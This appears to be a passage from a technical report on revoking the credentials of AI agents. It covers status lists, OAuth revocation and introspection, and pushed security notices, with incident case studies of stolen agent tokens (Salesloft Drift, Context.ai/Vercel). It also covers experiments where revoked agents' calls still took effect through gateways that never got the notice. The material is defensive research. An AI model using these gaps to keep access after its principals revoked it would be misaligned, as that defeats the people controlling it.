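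The list also has its own expiry date, after which verifiers must not rely on it. If the time to live is one minute and each list expires two hours after the issuer signs it, a thief normally has about a minute after the new list comes out. If the server hosting the list fails, the payment company can keep using its last copy for up to two hours, and honest agents keep working. With hourly certificates, the longest outage an agent was sure to survive equalled the shortest time a thief had left. With a status list, the thief's time can be much shorter than the outage, unless the thief can take the server down or block the payment company's downloads.

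An expiry date far in the future effectively removes the upper limit on the delay. The sample list in the IETF draft has a time to live of 12 hours but expires 7,000 days after its issue, more than 19 years later. Programmers copy such samples, even though they are only illustrations. Anyone who gave a verifier an old copy of such a list could make a revoked credential look valid for years, unless the verifier set its own limit on the list's age. Looker and colleagues recommend an expiry date but don't require one.

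The holder of a credential may also deliver the status list, much as a web server staples an OCSP reply. A thief can abuse either method by saving an old copy and presenting it after the credential is revoked. The W3C standard allows the payment company to ignore the agent's copy and fetch a newer one, and the company probably should do so for payments.

### When the list is missing

If a verifier has no usable copy of the status list and can't download one, it has to choose between failing open and failing closed. The W3C procedure ends in a "retrieval error" instead of a status. The IETF draft says that verifiers "should" reject the credential, which in IETF standards, unlike "must", allows exceptions for good reasons.

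According to the IETF record, Orie Steele, an IETF reviewer who also co-wrote the W3C standard, objected in January 2026 to a rule in the IETF draft that verifiers "should" reject a credential whose position lay beyond the end of its list. Steele asked what it would mean to accept a credential whose status nobody could determine. Looker and colleagues changed "should" to "must" for that case, but "should" still applies to other failures, including a failed download.

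The payment company has good reason to fail closed, because it could keep using its old list until the expiry date. If it hasn't been able to get a new list for two hours, something is badly wrong. But many credentials share one list, so publishing it late can stop all of a company's agents at once.

### Positions for short-lived agents

Each new credential needs a new position on the list, even if it replaces an expired credential. If the furniture maker ran 40 agents and renewed their tokens every hour, it would use 960 positions a day and fill a list of the minimum length in about four and a half months. With single-use tokens, one agent making one call a second would fill the same list in 36 hours.

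An issuer can withdraw a list once every credential on it has expired, so grouping credentials with similar expiry dates on the same list helps. Looker and colleagues warn that this grouping can reveal something about the holders. A list offers little for a token that lasts five minutes, since the token may expire before some verifiers have replaced their stored copies of the list.

Neither standard has a way to link an agent's list position to those of the agents it has started. If the purchasing agent passes part of its authority to a helper with its own credential, the helper's bit stays at 0 when the furniture maker revokes the purchasing agent. The furniture maker would have to keep its own record of every helper and change each bit. If the helper's credential comes from another issuer, that issuer has to find out about the revocation before it can change the bit.

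### The European wallet

The European Digital Identity Wallet has this problem and handles it with a legal duty. The wallet is a phone app that will hold official credentials, such as a person's identity data. EU member states must each offer at least one by the end of 2026, according to *The runtime challenge for EUDI Wallets* by Promon, which sells app security. If the owner loses the phone, the company that provides the app can revoke the wallet but not the identity credential inside, which comes from a different issuer.

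*Revocation chaining*, a guide for developers, explains how revoking a wallet leads to revoking the identity credential. The wallet provider publishes two IETF status lists, one for the wallet apps and one for the keys that protect their credentials. The issuer of the identity credential publishes a third list. The issuer must check each wallet against the provider's two lists at least once every 24 hours and revoke the identity credential if it finds a revocation on either. A shop or bank that checks a person's identity reads only the third list.

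The chain works without anyone notifying anyone else, but it is slow. If the issuer checks at nine every morning and the owner reports the phone stolen at 9:05, the identity credential can stay valid for almost 24 hours. A bank that keeps the issuer's list for 12 hours could accept the credential for almost 36 hours after the report. That may be tolerable for a phone that also needs its owner's PIN or fingerprint, but an agent whose key was stolen would have no such second barrier.

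The duty applies only to the identity credential. Issuers of other credentials in the wallet can choose to check for revoked wallets in the same way. Deleting or revoking the identity credential doesn't revoke the wallet, but it does change the wallet's official state from "valid" back to "operational".

In this scheme, a wallet's proof that it is genuine may last only a few hours, but the provider must maintain the proof's position on the status list for as long as any identity credential based on it remains valid. An agent platform would need the same rule, since a helper agent can keep running after the token its parent used to start it expires. All wallets with the same type of key storage may share one position, so if that type proves insecure, the provider can mark them all by changing a single bit. An agent platform could do the same for all agents running a faulty version of its software.

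BMI's *Status Management*, part of the German interior ministry's published design for the country's wallet, distinguishes credentials that the issuer signs in advance from those it generates for each transaction. Only those signed in advance need revocation, and the ministry considers both status lists and ordinary revocation lists for them. A credential made for one transaction is not used again, so the issuer can decline to make the next one instead of revoking it, but it has to be online for every transaction.

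The wallet's designers are also looking for a more private method than a numbered position in a list. Flamini, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Privacy-Preserving Revocation for the EUDI Wallet* that the specifications now include anonymous credentials and name four ways to revoke them. Some use an accumulator, a short value that stands for a whole set of credentials. The holder can prove its credential is still in the set without showing which one it is. Looker and colleagues think such methods still have trouble with large numbers of credentials and lack finished standards.

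### Agent proposals that use a list

The clearest adoption of status lists for agents is in the NANDA index, a proposed directory of AI agents. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose giving each agent a signed description of its abilities and network addresses. Companies or certification bodies would vouch for particular claims in the description, and verifiers would check the status of those claims through the W3C's list. An IETF list could equally well cover the OAuth access tokens that many agents already carry. Other agent proposals use different methods, such as the short lifetimes and pushed notices that Kasselman and colleagues favour.

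Raskar and colleagues promise "sub-second revocation" and say that credentials lasting less than five minutes make it possible. Expiry alone can't provide it, because a credential stolen just after it is issued can work for nearly five minutes. A status list could provide it only if the issuer published each change within a fraction of a second and every verifier downloaded a new copy for almost every call. Doing so would lose most of the efficiency gained by sharing a list.

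If every five-minute credential had its own position, each agent would use 288 positions a day, and about 455 agents would fill a minimum-length list every day. Raskar and colleagues expect billions or trillions of agents. The list would make more sense for claims that last for months, such as a certification body's statement that an agent has passed a security test, with the five-minute credentials left to expire.

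## The Salesloft Drift breach, 2025: stolen tokens of an AI chat agent

An issuer can revoke a credential only after somebody notices that something is wrong. In August 2025, attackers used tokens belonging to an AI chat agent called Drift to copy customer records from hundreds of companies, and nobody revoked the tokens for 12 days. Several of the companies involved published dated accounts of the breach, which show how much of that time went on noticing the theft and how much on stopping it.

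### What the attackers took

Companies used Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, to chat with visitors to their websites. Customers could connect Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and to other services such as Google Workspace. An administrator logged in to Salesforce and authorised Drift, and Salesforce gave Drift OAuth tokens. Salesforce both issued and verified these tokens. Drift held tokens for hundreds of customers in one place.

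Between March and June 2025, attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code. They later reached Drift's servers on AWS and took customers' OAuth tokens. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, dated the whole intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. Salesloft, now Clari/Salesloft, published its notices about the breach in its *Trust Center*.

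The attackers used the tokens in Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence team and Mandiant. They mainly wanted more credentials, such as AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake, which people had typed into customer records. Google's team told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact.

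### Who revoked the tokens, and when

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Administrators had to reauthorise the connection to keep using it. Salesloft wrote in its first notice that it had detected the problem that day. It later told customers that the incident had not affected anyone who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce.

This turned out to be wrong. On 28 August, Google's team confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for the Drift Email feature and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, eight days after the first round of revocations. Salesforce announced the same day that it had disabled its connection to Drift, and a few hours later it cut off every other Salesloft product, according to Martin in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft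 Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks*.

| Stolen credentials | First known misuse, or theft | Cut off | By whom | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | 8 August | 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | 12 days |
| Drift Email's tokens for Google Workspace | 9 August | 28 August | Google | 19 days |
| 104 Cloudflare API tokens found in stolen records | 17 August | 26–29 August | Cloudflare | 9–12 days |

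The first two windows are minimums, because the attackers must have had the tokens before they used them.

By Salesloft's account, detection took nearly all of the 12 days, and the decision and the revocation together took less than a day. Revocation was also as easy as it can be, because Salesforce had issued the tokens and held the data, so no other company had to be notified. A better revocation protocol could have saved a few hours at most.

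### What an earlier alarm would have changed

Cloudflare (2025), which used Drift on its own website, published a timeline to the second. The attackers first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and retrieved some records the next day. On 14 August they spent several hours counting records and learning how much they could request without attracting attention, then stayed away for almost two days. They counted records once more on 16 August. At 11:11 on 17 August they began copying the text of Cloudflare's support cases, and they finished in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the stolen tokens three days later, and Cloudflare saw no activity by the attackers in between.

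So the attackers had access to the account for about 109 hours before the main theft. If the first login had set off an alarm and someone had responded in about half an hour, as the furniture maker's engineer did, the attackers would have obtained little more than a list of the record types in the account.

Such an alarm was feasible because Drift connected to other services only from a known set of internet addresses. Salesloft told customers to treat any successful login with a Drift token from another address as suspicious. The attackers used rented servers and the anonymising network Tor. *The Salesloft incident* (2025), by Okta, a company that sells login services, says the attackers replayed the stolen tokens, which a bearer token allows from any computer. A verifier that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's addresses would have refused these calls without needing to hear from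 the issuer. This rule wouldn't stop a thief who works from the agent's own servers, and these attackers had gained access to Drift's servers.

### What customers had to replace themselves

Salesloft changed the client keys it managed centrally, which it says invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens. It could not do the same for API keys, so customers who had used them to connect Drift to other services had to revoke the old key at each service and create a new one. The thief could still use any key a customer overlooked.

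Drift's customers also had to deal with unrelated credentials that appeared in the stolen records. Cloudflare searched the text that the attackers had copied and found 104 of its own API tokens, which its customers had pasted into support requests. Revoking Drift's tokens on 20 August had not disabled these, and Cloudflare didn't know it had a reason to look for them until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August. It replaced them between 26 and 29 August and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

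Cloudflare notified its customers on 2 September. If a customer had pasted a password for another company's service into a support case, the attackers had already had it for 16 days, and only the customer could change it. The attackers evidently tried the credentials they found. On 9 August they had tested a Cloudflare API token of unknown origin, which Cloudflare's server rejected because it was no longer valid.

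Salesforce also disabled its connection to Salesloft's main product as a precaution, although investigators had found no malicious activity there. Sales staff could still use the product, but they could no longer import records from Salesforce or open their forecasts. Salesloft took all of Drift offline from 5 to 16 September, but the company's other AI agents, such as one that researches accounts, kept working on records they had copied from Salesforce before the disconnection. Revoking an agent's token stops it from fetching more data but does not remove the data it already has.

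### Asking the issuer to revoke a token

The IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), which engineers usually call RFC 7009, defines a request for cancelling an OAuth token.

1. The client, meaning the program that received the token, sends the token to the issuer's revocation address over an encrypted connection. It includes its own client credentials.
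2. The issuer checks those credentials and checks that it gave the token to this client. If it didn't, it refuses the request.
3. The issuer invalidates the token. If this is a refresh token, the issuer should also invalidate every access token based on the same authorisation, provided it is able to revoke access tokens.
4. The issuer confirms success. It does so even if the token was already invalid, since the client has what it wanted. If the issuer answers that it is temporarily unavailable, the client must assume that the token still works, and can try again later.

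The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. When a client revokes an access token, the issuer may leave the matching refresh token active. If an engineer at the furniture maker revokes only the stolen ten o'clock access token, the thief could therefore still use the refresh token to get a new access token.

Lodderstedt and colleagues intended the revocation request mainly for when a user logs out or uninstalls an app and nobody needs the token any more, rather than as a defence against theft. The client has to send the request and include the token in it. In the Drift breach, the client was the company that the attackers had broken into, and its customers normally never see the tokens it holds for them. Cloudflare, one of those customers, instead disabled Drift's user account in Salesforce and revoked its client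 ID and secrets there. The standard allows this and warns clients that an issuer or an account owner may cancel their tokens at any time.

### Asking whether a token is still active

A revocation request changes the issuer's records, but the carrier and the payment company keep their own. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), also known as RFC 7662, defines a way for them to check a token with the issuer. The verifier sends the issuer the token it received, and the issuer reports whether the token is active.

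This follows the same pattern as OCSP, but "active" is a more useful answer than OCSP's "good" because it generally means that the issuer created the token and that it has neither expired nor been revoked. The issuer can add who authorised the token, which client received it, what it permits and when it expires. For an inactive token, the issuer should reply only that it is inactive, without giving the reason. The verifier must prove its identity before asking, because otherwise a thief could submit guesses until one turned out to be a working token.

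Richer allows a verifier to store the answer until the token expires, but warns that a revoked token keeps working until the stored answer expires. A company that handles very sensitive data can choose to store nothing and ask every time.

Each answer covers one token, so unlike with a shared status list, the load grows with the number of agents. If the payment company stores answers for one minute, 40 agents making payments all day cause up to 57,600 queries.

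### Tokens that work without asking

The token's design determines whether the verifier has to check with the issuer. A reference token is a meaningless string that points to a record in the issuer's database, so the verifier has to ask the issuer what it means. The issuer revokes the token by deleting the record.

A self-contained token carries the agent's identity, permissions and expiry time, all signed by the issuer. The payment company can check it with the issuer's public key without contacting the furniture maker, so the checks are fast and keep working while the furniture maker's server is down. But revocation doesn't change the token, so its signature is still correct and its expiry time is still in the future. Lodderstedt and colleagues noted in 2013 that revoking such a token immediately would take extra communication between issuer and verifier, which nobody had yet standardised.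 Introspection and status lists are now two standard ways to do this, but a verifier has to choose to use one. In the furniture maker's case, a verifier that checked with the issuer on every call would have refused the stolen token a minute after the revocation, while one that checked only the signature and expiry time would have accepted it until it expired at eleven.

The Drift attackers had refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so short-lived access tokens could not have kept them out. If each access token had lasted an hour, the attackers could have used 288 of them over 12 days, all created by the issuer.

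A limit on the refresh token's lifetime would have done more. A token limited to seven days would have expired during the attack, but an administrator at every customer would have had to log in and authorise Drift again each week, and attackers who still had access to Drift's servers could have collected the new token too. *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft from the IETF's OAuth working group, would let an issuer tell the client when its refresh token and the user's authorisation will end.

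### Revoking everything a user has authorised

The standard revocation request requires a copy of the token, which someone who discovers a compromised account usually doesn't have. In the draft *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026), who works at Okta, proposes a request that names a user instead. A company's security software, or the service its employees log in with, would send the issuer the user's email address or identifier. The issuer must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and make the user log in again before it issues any new ones. It should also invalidate the access tokens, but this is optional because an issuer of self-contained tokens may have no way to do it. The draft refers such issuers to status lists.

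A success reply to a revocation request means only that the issuer has started revoking. An issuer with many servers may finish later, so a security team needs a second message to be sure every session has ended. The issuer can send that message as a pushed security event, but doesn't have to.

A thief able to send these requests could log a whole company out of its software. Parecki therefore recommends that each request be signed, expire after five minutes and work at only one issuer. Parecki also wants issuers that serve many companies to let each company revoke only its own users' tokens.

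The request works well for an agent that has its own user account, since one message to an issuer ends all of the agent's access there. It works less well if 300 employees have each authorised the same agent. The company would have to send 300 requests to each outside service, and each request would also disconnect every other app that the employee uses with that service. An agent that works at night would then have to wait until the employee logged in the next morning.

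Even these benefits are some way off. Parecki submitted the draft as an individual, it has no formal standing at the IETF, and it expired in August 2026.

### Context.ai and Vercel, 2026

A second agent company, Context.ai, lost its users' OAuth tokens in March 2026. Its workspace, launched in June 2025, let AI agents build documents, presentations and spreadsheets and act in the user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says the company identified and stopped a break-in to its AWS servers, hired the security firm CrowdStrike and notified one customer it had identified as affected. The company also shut down the servers and the whole product.

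Shutting down the servers did not revoke the tokens. On 19 April, Context.ai learned from information provided by the hosting company Vercel that the attacker had probably also taken OAuth tokens before the shutdown. The attacker used one of them to get into a Google Workspace account at Vercel. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the agents "Allow All" permissions.

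According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. Customers store settings for their programs there, including API keys and database passwords, and the attacker read the settings that customers hadn't marked as sensitive.

The attacker had then held the token for 19 to 49 days, depending on when in March they took it. Trend Micro, a security company, also places the token's first use at Vercel in March. Its timeline includes a Vercel customer's statement that OpenAI had warned them of a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's public notice. Trend Micro marks this as coming from a single source.

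Context.ai detected the intrusion weeks before it detected the stolen tokens, and the exposure window stayed open in between. Salesloft made a smaller version of the same mistake when it assumed that only the Salesforce tokens were at risk. Each company would have been safer to assume that the attacker had copied every token on its servers, and to revoke them all. For Context.ai, this would have barely affected its users, because it was closing the product anyway. A company has to send standard revocation requests before it deletes its token database, because each request must contain the token. Context.ai might also have needed another company's help, because its agents reached users' applications through that company's service.

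Vercel likewise tells its customers to replace stolen keys before deleting a project or account, because deletion doesn't stop the keys from working at the services that issued them. As after Heartbleed, a new key helps only if the owner also cancels the old one. Context.ai's Google app had hundreds of users across many organisations, so Vercel published the app's identifier to let other companies check whether their employees had authorised it. Vercel declared the incident closed on 16 October, 180 days after its first notice.

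### What tool servers leave to revoke

Many of the servers that give agents their tools are in Drift's position. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched the internet and confirmed 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol.

| How the server identifies callers | Servers | Share | What its operator can revoke |
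|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% | Nothing, short of closing or blocking the server |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% | The key, usually by hand |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% | Access and refresh tokens, if the issuer supports it |

The problem in the first row is less serious than it looks, because most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations. But one let anyone read more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. The company had no credential to revoke because reading the records didn't require one.

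The researchers tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one security flaw in each. On 96.6% of them, the flaws involved how the server registers new clients, for example by letting an anonymous caller register under an address it chooses. Blocking a misbehaving client on such a server may achieve little, since it can register again under a new name. The team could test only servers that allow automatic registration and are open to outsiders, so the 119 are not a random sample. It looked for nine types of flaw, including login codes that work twice. It did not look for overlong token lifetimes or servers that ignore revocations, so the flaw rate doesn't show how often either occurs.

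Of those 119 servers, 81 were also authorised to use other services on their users' behalf. A server for the note-taking service Notion, for instance, accepts one token from the agent and uses a different one, issued by Notion, to read the user's notes. If the furniture maker revokes its agent's token for that server, the agent loses access, but the server's Notion token keeps working until somebody revokes it at Notion. A thief who breaks into the server can use that token as the Drift attackers did, even if the furniture maker stopped using the agent months earlier.

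## Two 2026 studies of revocations that were delivered but did not stop the work

With introspection and status lists, a verifier has to query the issuer or download a list to learn of a revocation. The issuer can instead push a notice to the verifier as soon as it revokes a credential. Two 2026 studies looked at what can still go wrong. In one, a server received and stored the notice, but half of the agent's calls went through. In the other, work an agent had already scheduled ran after its owner had cancelled the task.

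### How a pushed notice works

The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security notices between organisations. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) calls the sender a transmitter and the recipient a receiver. The furniture maker's identity server could be the transmitter and the payment company the receiver.

1. The payment company asks the identity server to open a stream, and says which kinds of event it wants and where to send them. It can also choose to collect the notices itself by polling.
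2. It names the subjects it wants to hear about, in this case the purchasing agent.
3. At 10:25 an engineer ends the agent's session, the period of access that began when the agent logged in. The identity server writes a notice that gives the agent's identifier and the kind of event, and signs it.
4. The payment company receives the notice, checks the signature, stores the notice and replies that it has accepted it.
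5. The payment company refuses the agent's next call.

A companion standard, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines eight kinds of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in how risky a user or device seems. It covers "robotic" users as well as human ones. A notice can name one session, or it can name a combination such as a user and a device and cover every session that matches. The furniture maker could therefore end all of its agent's sessions at the payment company with one notice. The standard's list of credential types includes certificates and verifiable credentials but not API keys, though a transmitter and a receiver can agree to add them.

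The OpenID Foundation approved the final standards in September 2025. Nine companies, including Google, IBM and Okta, had already demonstrated working versions at a London conference that year, according to Biometric Update's *OpenID approves 3 standards for sharing real time digital identity security signals*. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for three of the eight events: revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance with security rules. A product doesn't have to support all three.

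A notice can still get lost under these rules. While a stream is paused, the transmitter should hold notices and send them later, but it may drop some. While a stream is disabled, the transmitter doesn't keep notices. It may also pause, disable or delete a stream after a period of receiver inactivity. If a receiver asks to add a subject, the transmitter may ignore the request and still report success, for example because the subject doesn't want that receiver to get notices. Revocations are rare, so a receiver often can't tell a quiet stream from a broken one, and the framework lets it request a test notice to check.

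Delivering a notice doesn't oblige the receiver to act on it. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each deployment decide whether a notice is only information or something the receiver must enforce. Backman, Jones and colleagues add in *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, the IETF standard for push delivery, that notices are not commands. They tell receivers to reply as soon as they have checked and stored a notice, and to do any further work afterwards, so that the transmitter doesn't have to wait. The furniture maker would therefore normally get the payment company's reply before the payment company had refused any calls. After replying, the receiver can't count on getting the notice again.

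### Microsoft's 28-hour tokens

Microsoft runs the best-known system of this kind, Continuous Access Evaluation. Microsoft previewed it in October 2020 and fully released it in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft's email, file-sharing and chat services subscribe to events from its identity service, Entra. Microsoft lists five such events, all about user accounts: somebody deletes or disables the account, changes its password, turns on multifactor login or revokes all its refresh tokens, or Entra detects a high risk that the account is compromised.

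After such an event, the email service refuses the user's access token even though it hasn't expired, and tells the user's program to get a new one from Entra. Entra then checks the account again and may ask the user to log in. The program has to understand this message. Older programs assumed a token worked until it expired, so they would keep sending the same one.

Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that an event can take up to 15 minutes to reach its services, long enough for a thief making one call a second to make 900 calls. With the full 15-minute delay, the exposure window in the furniture maker's token theft would have been 35 minutes instead of 31 (12 for detection, 8 for the decision and 15 for the notice). Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day, so Microsoft advises administrators who need them to take effect sooner to revoke the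 user's sessions as well. The system doesn't support guest accounts, which give outsiders access to an organisation's files. This is a serious gap for agents because they often work across company boundaries.

Microsoft can withdraw access before a token expires, so it lets tokens last up to 28 hours in programs that support early withdrawal. Its default is one hour. It had tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its products less reliable without removing the risk. Long-lived tokens also let agents keep working through longer outages at the issuer, and a pushed notice can still end a thief's access early.

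If the notice doesn't take effect, though, the thief has up to 28 hours and could make 100,800 calls, compared with 3,600 in an hour. Microsoft says the longer lifetime doesn't weaken security. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), written for administrators, is less sure that longer lifetimes are good. It suggests also binding tokens to a device, so that a thief with a stolen refresh token can't get new access tokens. The long lifetime is safe only if every service that accepts the token receives the notices and acts on them.

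### Six stages of a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when that last condition fails. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who tested browsers.) Liu, Yu and Zhang divide a revocation into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed notice |
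| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the credential and has confirmed this with a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set observation period |

A receiver often passes notices on to several gateways, which make the actual decisions about an agent's calls. The payment company, for instance, might have one server that receives notices and eight gateways that approve payments. Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has confirmed it, and a separate check at the tools finds that nothing forbidden took effect:

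$$\text{complete} = C_0 \;\land\; C_4 \text{ at every gateway} \;\land\; C_5 \text{ at every gateway}$$

They prove that nobody can tell from stages C0 to C3 alone whether a revocation is complete. Two runs can have the same notice and identical records up to C3. In the first, every gateway refuses the agent's calls. In the second, the connection between the receiver and one gateway fails, and that gateway keeps accepting calls, one of which takes effect. The revocation is complete only in the first run, but a program that sees only the records up to C3 must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them.

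The proof allows an exception if the gateways fail closed, meaning that they refuse all calls after losing contact with their receivers, as heartbeat designs require. If each gateway did this after a minute without contact, the issuer could record the revocation, wait a little over a minute and know that no gateway was still accepting the credential. But a broken connection would also stop honest agents.

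### The receiver that stored the notice

Liu and colleagues then reproduced the failure on 16 rented AWS servers. Eight ran gateways, and two ran receivers, A and B, each responsible for four gateways. Another ran Keycloak, a free identity server, as the issuer and transmitter. The other five ran Keycloak's database, a file service, a database service, a program that made the agent's calls, and a program that caused the fault.

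The 225 calls came from recorded runs of MCPMark, a benchmark for AI agents. The researchers hadn't kept the original contents of the calls, so they replaced each one with a harmless action that created a file or added a database row. They counted the files and rows to see which calls had worked instead of relying on the gateways' reports.

To create the fault, the researchers added a firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only its control connections to the gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the agent's calls could still reach the gateways. The researchers ran 30 rounds, each with a normal phase, a faulty phase and a recovery phase. In each phase they logged in to Keycloak, logged out to trigger the notice, and then made all 225 calls.

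| Phase | Receiver B's response to the notice | Receiver B's gateways that confirmed | Calls that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | acknowledged and stored | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |
| Fault | acknowledged and stored | 0 of 4 | 112 of 225 |
| Recovery | already stored | 4 of 4 | 0 of 225 |

The results were the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of 16 servers. Over 30 rounds, 3,360 calls took effect after the logout, half on files and half on database rows.

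The 112 calls make up 49.78% of the total, a share that the experiment's design fixed in advance. The researchers distributed the calls evenly among the eight gateways, and receiver B served four of them. If it had served only one, about an eighth of the calls would have gone through. The experiment shows what happens once a receiver loses contact with its gateways, but the researchers note that it does not estimate how often that happens in practice.

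No part of the notification system reported a problem. Keycloak received an acknowledgement, so it recorded the notice as delivered, and there was no reason to resend it. A test notice would probably have succeeded too, because the connection to the receiver was working.

In a separate experiment, a receiver that polled Keycloak instead of waiting for a push also got its notice, and its gateway then refused every call. But polling can't recover a notice that a receiver has already acknowledged, because Keycloak no longer holds it for delivery. To repair the failure, somebody has to detect that gateway confirmations are missing, or the transmitter has to keep the notice until the confirmations arrive.

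Keycloak's support for these notices is still experimental, and the researchers wrote the receivers and gateways themselves. To check that their own gateway code wasn't responsible, they repeated the test on one machine with Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for access decisions. They ran two copies, one for files and one for the database, and cut off the file copy. All 112 file calls took effect, and the database copy refused all 113 database calls.

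### With a live agent

Recorded calls don't change when a gateway refuses one, so Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that chose each step after seeing the previous result. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on ten file and database tasks. After the agent's first tool call, but before it saw the result, the researchers logged out its session and waited until both receivers had the logout notice.

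With normal delivery, the agent made 31 further calls in 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 further calls in 20 runs, and the gateways allowed them all, resulting in 145 changes to files and databases. In five of the 40 runs, the agent made no further calls. In the rest, it gave up after about two calls when they were refused, but made about 19 when they were allowed.

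The difference between 31 and 344 reflects how refusals change an agent's behaviour and doesn't measure how much harm revocation prevents. The model was also weak. It completed its task in only four runs, even though nobody revoked anything in 20 of the 60, so a more capable agent might behave quite differently.

### Repairs that cost too much

The researchers had hoped to show that one repair method works better than the alternatives. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, they compared ten ways of spreading revocations while an operator withheld notices from some gateways. They set limits in advance, including a maximum of 8.1 messages per gateway. Two methods did well when the operator withheld notices from 20% of the gateways. In one, the issuer pushes notices, gateways pass on notices that others have missed, and everyone can read a shared log. In the other, each gateway reads a signed log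 of revocations every ten seconds.

| Gateways without notices | Method | Forbidden calls allowed per gateway | Messages per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Reading a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Reading a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

Push with repair let through far fewer forbidden calls, but it barely stayed within the message limit at 20% and exceeded it at 50%. An operator might well accept three or four extra messages to prevent about 49 forbidden calls. The researchers still reported the result as a failure because they had fixed the limit beforehand. Plain push without repair failed even at 20%, because the gateways that received no notice never learned of the revocation.

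A schedule that took account of risk also failed to reduce harm on recorded agent runs. It had seemed to reduce harm in earlier modelling, and the researchers expected a reduction of at least 30%, but harm was slightly higher, by an amount that could be due to chance.

They also built a monitor that reports a revocation as complete, partly enforced, uncertain or violated. It needs a confirmation from every gateway and evidence about every expected call, and a late confirmation never reverses a "violated" verdict. They tested it on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating a stored notice as proof of completion gave seven false reports of success, and relying on gateway confirmations alone gave five. The monitor gave none, but the researchers wrote both the monitor and the cases. Its verdict covers only the listed gateways, calls and observation period, so an action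 that takes effect later wouldn't count.

### Work already in the queue

Some of the agent's work may have passed the gateways before the revocation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, illustrate this with the example of a shared worker that has authority from two separate sources, which they call roots.

In the furniture maker's case, the freight carrier might have a planning agent that works for both the furniture maker and a flooring company. At 10:20 the purchasing agent reserves a lorry and leaves a message in the carrier's queue, asking the planning agent to confirm the booking. At 10:25 the furniture maker successfully cancels the task and revokes the token, and its agent's process ends. At 10:30 the planning agent reads the message and confirms the booking. The planning agent doesn't need the revoked token, because the carrier checked it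 when accepting the reservation.

None of the three steps is guaranteed to prevent this. The Model Context Protocol lets a cancellation take effect gradually, and A2A, a protocol agents use to hand each other work, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. The standard OAuth revocation request, defined in RFC 7009, invalidates a token but doesn't stop work already started with it.

The carrier could shut down the planning agent, but that would also stop the flooring company's deliveries. If the agent continues unchanged, it might finish the furniture maker's booking under the flooring company's permission. Zhu and Wang want the carrier to close everything that depends on the furniture maker's authority and leave the rest alone. If both companies had ordered the same delivery and either one's permission was enough, the agent could continue only after the carrier reauthorised that exact job under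 the flooring company's permission alone. If the delivery needed both permissions, it would have to stop.

### A cut at the issuer, a fence at each provider

Zhu and Wang's method has two main steps. The first is a cut, in which the issuer retires the current version of the furniture maker's grant in a permanent record. From then on, nobody can issue or extend permissions under that version. The issuer also makes a fixed list of the messages already on their way between providers. The cut does not affect permissions that agents already hold.

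Each provider then adds a fence, a rule in its own system that blocks any action based on the retired grant. Providers do this at different times, so the old permissions work a little longer at some than at others. The following times are invented.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | The purchasing agent reserves the lorry and queues its message | The carrier accepts both |
| 10:25 | The issuer makes the cut | No new permissions under the old grant |
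| 10:26 | The payment company receives a request for the deposit | It pays, because it has no fence yet |
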